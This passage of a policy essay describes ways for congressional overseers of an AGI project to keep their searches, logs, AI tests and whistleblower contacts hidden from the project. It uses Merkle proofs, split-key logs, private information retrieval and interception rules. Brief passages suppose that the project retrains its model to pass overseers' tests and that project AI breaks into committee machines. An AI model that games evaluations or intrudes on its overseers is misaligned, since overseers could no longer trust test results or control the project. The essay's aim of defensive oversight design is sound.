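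Such a proof could have helped settle whether the CIA had delivered the Panetta Review. With a signed root, the aides could have proved that a delivery included the reports, or would have had to admit that they could not.

Internet engineers already use this method to catch fraudulent website certificates, the digital credentials that show a browser it has reached the real site. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes public logs of certificates that anyone can audit. A newer draft standard, *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), is closer to what a committee would need. Under the draft, the organisation that issues certificates keeps a log of them. Before outside parties sign the log's current state, they check that the organisation has only added entries. A short "consistency proof" shows that a later version of the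 log still contains everything in an earlier one.

A committee could ask for the same proof with each new delivery. If the project had a good reason to withdraw a document, it would add a note saying so and leave the old fingerprint in place. But fingerprints cannot show that the project delivered everything it should have, because they cover only the documents it handed over.

### Who should be able to open the logs?

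The committee's machines still need a query log, because an aide might leak a document or spy for a foreign government. The project should not hold that log, given what Bondi did with Jayapal's searches. But the committee should not be able to open or edit it alone either, since its security staff may break the rules, as James Wolfe did.

The machines could encrypt each entry as they record it, so that nobody can read the log without a secret key. Software would then split the key between the committee and the outside security officer. If the key were 1011, for example, the committee might receive four random digits, 0110. The officer would then receive 1101, which has a 1 wherever the key differs from the committee's digits and a 0 elsewhere. Neither part alone reveals anything about the key, but comparing the two parts in the same way gives 1011 again. A real key would be much longer, often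 256 digits.

The committee's part could be split again between the chair and the ranking member, since a chair from the president's party might be willing to open the log for the project.

If a secret leaked, the project would tell the officer which document it came from. The officer and the committee would open only the entries for that document, which is possible if the machines use a different key for each document. They would learn who had read the document without learning what else those people had read. If the committee refused to cooperate, the officer could ask a judge to order it to.

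A sealed log would not catch a spy who was still copying files. Software on the committee's machines should therefore alert the officer if, say, someone printed more than 500 pages in a day. The alert would name the person but not the documents. To stop the committee from deleting awkward entries, the machines could also send the officer the log's Merkle root every night. The root would reveal nothing about what the aides had read, but it would no longer match the log if anyone changed it.

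### Fetching a document without revealing which one

If an agency refuses to let its documents leave, as the CIA did in 2009, overseers could try private information retrieval, a way to fetch a record from a server without revealing to the server which record it was. *Private Information Retrieval*, a 1998 paper by Chor, Goldreich and colleagues, explains that with one server, a reader who wants perfect privacy essentially has to download the whole database, which a committee with its own copy of the documents has already done.

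With two servers that hold identical copies, the reader can receive much less data. Suppose each server stores six records, each a single 0 or 1, and an aide wants record 4. The aide's computer chooses a random set of record numbers and sends it to server A. It sends server B the same set with 4 added, or with 4 removed if the set already included it.

| Record | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
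| Value | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| In the set sent to server A | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| In the set sent to server B | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Each server reports whether its set contains an odd or even number of 1s. Server A counts three, which is odd, and server B counts four, which is even. The sets differ only in record 4, so record 4 must be a 1. If the answers had matched, it would have been a 0. Each server has seen only a random set, so it cannot work out which record the aide wanted. To send a whole document, the servers do the same calculation for every digit in the file.

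The method fails if the servers compare the sets. Chor and colleagues argue that collusion would be as risky for a server's owner as fraud is for a bank, but they advise people with even more to lose not to rely on this deterrent. *A Unified Framework for Constructing Information-Theoretic Private Information Retrieval* (2025) describes a type of scheme that protects the reader even if some, but not all, servers collude. Two agencies that answer to the same president would be a poor choice to hold the copies. A court might be a safer place for the second copy. If the project would let the committee hold that copy, the committee would not need the method.

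Private retrieval also requires more computation. In the two-server example, each server has to go through about half the database for every request. An aide could reduce the computation by revealing, for example, the document's year and hiding only which document from that year they wanted.

Newer methods need only one server. The aide's computer sends an encrypted request, and the server calculates an encrypted answer without being able to read either. The privacy depends on mathematical problems that nobody is known to be able to solve in a reasonable time. Mahdavi, Diaa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *ZipPIR*, compare the costs of several methods for a one-gigabyte database:

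| Method | What the reader must store | Data exchanged in advance | Data processed per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier methods that store only a key | A secret key | 0.6 to 13 megabytes | Under 1 gigabyte |
| SimplePIR | 128 megabytes | 128 megabytes | 10 gigabytes |
| Piano | 66 megabytes | 1 gigabyte | 126 gigabytes |
| ZipPIR | A secret key | 400 bytes | 3 gigabytes |

Piano is fast partly because it first sends the whole database through the reader's computer, which an agency that refused to hand over copies would not accept. ZipPIR does not do this. If it kept the same speed on a larger collection, each request would take about six seconds for 6.2 million pages stored as plain text (about 19 gigabytes), and about three and a half minutes if the pages were stored as scanned images.

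Aides would also need to search by keyword, because they rarely know a file's number. In *PILLAR*, Nguyen, Trieu and colleagues (2026) built a private search system that found documents among 8.8 million passages in as little as 0.098 seconds. But they designed it for public collections, and the server sends the collection to the reader during setup. They also assume the server follows the protocol. A dishonest server operator could damage one file and wait for the committee to complain, which would suggest that the committee had tried to read it.

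The project would also want to keep aides from reading files they did not need to know about. *P²RAG* (2026) describes a related safeguard in which the servers multiply the data by a hidden list of the documents the reader may receive, so the others should come back blank.

The server could still record when an aide connected and how many requests they made. These records would help the project notice bulk copying, but they would also show when the committee was busy. Private retrieval would be useless if the aide typed the request on a computer that the project monitored.

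### Testing the project's AI in private

Neither a separate copy nor private retrieval would fully protect aides who test an AI model. The model would probably have to stay on the project's computers, which would rule out a separate copy. Private retrieval only fetches stored records, but a model has to process an aide's question to answer it. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, could in principle hide the question, but it would probably be far too slow for a leading model.

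The project could set aside some computers for overseers and disconnect them from its network. The committee's technicians would load the model, run the tests, seal the logs and erase the machines. This would prevent routine monitoring. But the machines would still be in the project's building, and the technicians might not find a recording device hidden in the hardware.

The project might also retrain a model once it knew what the aides were testing, and fingerprints could help detect this. Before the first test, the technicians would calculate a fingerprint of the model's weights, which would take about half an hour for a two-terabyte model at one gigabyte a second. They would calculate it again before later tests and when the project put the model to use. A different fingerprint would show that the model had changed, though not why, so the aides would have to repeat their tests after every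 ordinary update. The technicians would need to do the calculation themselves, on the machine running the tests. Otherwise the project could provide the fingerprint of one model and run another.

Aides could also hide their real concerns among decoys, for example by mixing the 50 tests they cared about with 4,950 on unrelated subjects. Someone reading the log would then struggle to tell which suspicion had prompted the visit. The project could still train the model to pass all 5,000, so the aides should save some tests for later.

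### Britain's rule for intercepting legislators

Encryption in a reading room does not stop the government from tapping an overseer's phone. Britain's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* bars a Secretary of State, a senior minister, from issuing a warrant to intercept a member of Parliament's communications unless the prime minister agrees. The same rule covers members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, and the Act also requires the prime minister's approval for hacking a legislator's devices. It provides for Judicial Commissioners to approve interception warrants, and a prime minister generally cannot remove a commissioner without a vote in both Houses of Parliament.

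The *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024* lets the prime minister choose up to five Secretaries of State as stand-ins to decide on warrants. A stand-in can decide only if the matter is urgent and the prime minister is incapacitated or cannot use secure communications. The minister issuing the warrant cannot also act as the stand-in.

This rule prevents an intelligence official from quietly deciding to listen to a critic and makes the prime minister responsible for the decision. But the prime minister leads the executive and may have more to fear from an inquiry than the official does. The rule also does not mention legislators' staff, so an aide's conversation with a whistleblower might have no special protection. It concerns the interception of communications, so it would not obviously cover phone records like those American prosecutors obtained in 2017.

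Copying the rule in the United States would achieve little if the president was closely involved in the AGI project. Congress could instead require a judge's approval for any surveillance of the project's overseers or their aides, including access to their communications records. The application would have to identify the target, and a senior official with no role in the project would have to sign it.

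### Notice and leak investigations

Overseers can object to surveillance only if they know about it. Congress could extend its existing notice laws by requiring investigators to tell the chamber's lawyers within seven days of demanding an overseer's records. A judge could allow a delay if notice would endanger the investigation. Telling the lawyers first would let them challenge the demand without necessarily alerting a suspect.

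The chamber would also need to check that the notices arrived, since the three largest phone companies failed to give the Senate the notice their contracts required. It could test each company by arranging a practice demand every few months.

A committee could also give its overseers phones for this work and forbid them to use personal ones. Senator Wyden's office pointed out in 2025 that the Senate Sergeant at Arms was not allowed to help secure senators' personal and campaign phones. It also cited reports that Chinese hackers had intercepted the communications of specific senators and senior aides, so better phone security would protect overseers from foreign spies as well. Three smaller carriers, Google Fi Wireless, U.S. Mobile and Cape, have a policy of telling all customers about government demands whenever the law allows.

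If the project suspects an overseer of leaking, its officials should report the leak, identify the secret and then take no further part. The CIA's 2014 crimes report came from a lawyer with a stake in the Senate committee's inquiry. An agency outside the project should handle the leak investigation and examine the project's own staff as closely as the committee's. If that agency needs technical help, it could send the project written questions that don't identify a suspect. The same restrictions would have to apply to the project director's superiors, or the director could learn about the investigation from them.

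This would slow some investigations, because the people who understood the secret best would not be running them. In an emergency, the outside officer could let a project expert help, as long as the expert did not see the overseers' records.

### How project staff could talk to overseers

Employees may know about problems that the project's documents do not mention. But if they write to the committee from a work computer, the project may be able to obtain the message, as the CIA did with a whistleblowing official's emails in 2014. Sending secrets from a personal phone would be insecure and could be a crime.

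The committee could make it normal for employees to talk to its staff. Suppose the project has 1,000 employees and the committee interviews 50 each month in a SCIF it controls. Its aides choose 48 at random, and the other two have asked to be interviewed. An employee could ask by calling the committee from outside work and giving only a name. Every interview would last an hour, however much the employee had to say. Managers would know which 50 employees had been interviewed, but not which two had volunteered.

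The committee could hide which employee gave it information by interviewing everyone at a project, but this would work less well if AI replaced most of the staff. At a project with 50 employees, attending an interview would reveal nothing. But if only two people knew about a dangerous test, the managers would have only two suspects once the committee asked about it.

The law should also protect employees who give secrets directly to cleared overseers in that room, without requiring them to tell their managers or an inspector general first. It should forbid the project from asking what they said. If the project's monitoring picked up a message to the committee by accident, the security staff would have to seal it and send it to the outside officer.

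Some employees would use the interviews to pursue a grudge, and others would be mistaken, so aides would need to check what they heard against documents or tests. An employee working for a foreign government could also learn what worried Congress from the aides' questions. The aides should therefore ask everyone the same opening questions and reveal as little as possible.

### Would these measures have helped in 2014 and 2026?

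The committee's own computers would probably have prevented the CIA's search in 2014. If Senate aides had worked on them, CIA technicians could not have entered the committee's drive, and the agency would have had no record of what the aides opened or printed and no emails to reconstruct. It would have had to ask Feinstein how the committee knew about the Panetta Review.

A separate network would have given the committee more privacy, but without the CIA's faulty search tool, its aides might never have found the Panetta Review, some of its best evidence. The committee would also have had to get the CIA to agree to the arrangement in 2009 or fight for the documents in court.

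In the 2026 case, Bondi could not have brought Jayapal's search history to the hearing if members had read the Epstein files on Congress's own computers. The members' letter to Bondi, which House Oversight Committee Democrats published, said that more than a dozen Democrats and the Republican Thomas Massie had also used the department's computers. Separate machines would have protected their searches too, and Congress could have provided more than the department's four. If a victim's name had leaked, the committee and the outside officer could have opened the log to see who had read the file, which would have served the department's stated purpose in tracking searches.

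A signed agreement would have helped even if the members had used the department's computers. If it had allowed the department to record only the dates and times of visits, the log of their searches would have been a clear violation. But most of the members who complained were in the minority, and they would have needed the majority's help to force the department to sign.

### What could a determined agency still do?

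A determined project could hide a document before anyone calculated its fingerprint, or tell its staff not to write sensitive things down. It could give the committee a version with slightly different wording, so that a quotation in the press would reveal where the leak came from. The project would also learn something about the committee's interests from each request for more documents, even if the aides read the ones they already had in complete privacy.

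A project with AI that was good at finding software flaws might be able to break into the committee's machines. Keeping the machines offline would make this harder, but technicians would still have to load new documents, and one of these could contain malicious software. The technicians could first convert each file to plain text or images on a separate computer. This would remove most hidden code but might lose useful information.

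Encryption would not prevent leaks by committee staff. An aide who hoped to work for the project might tell its managers what the committee planned to ask.
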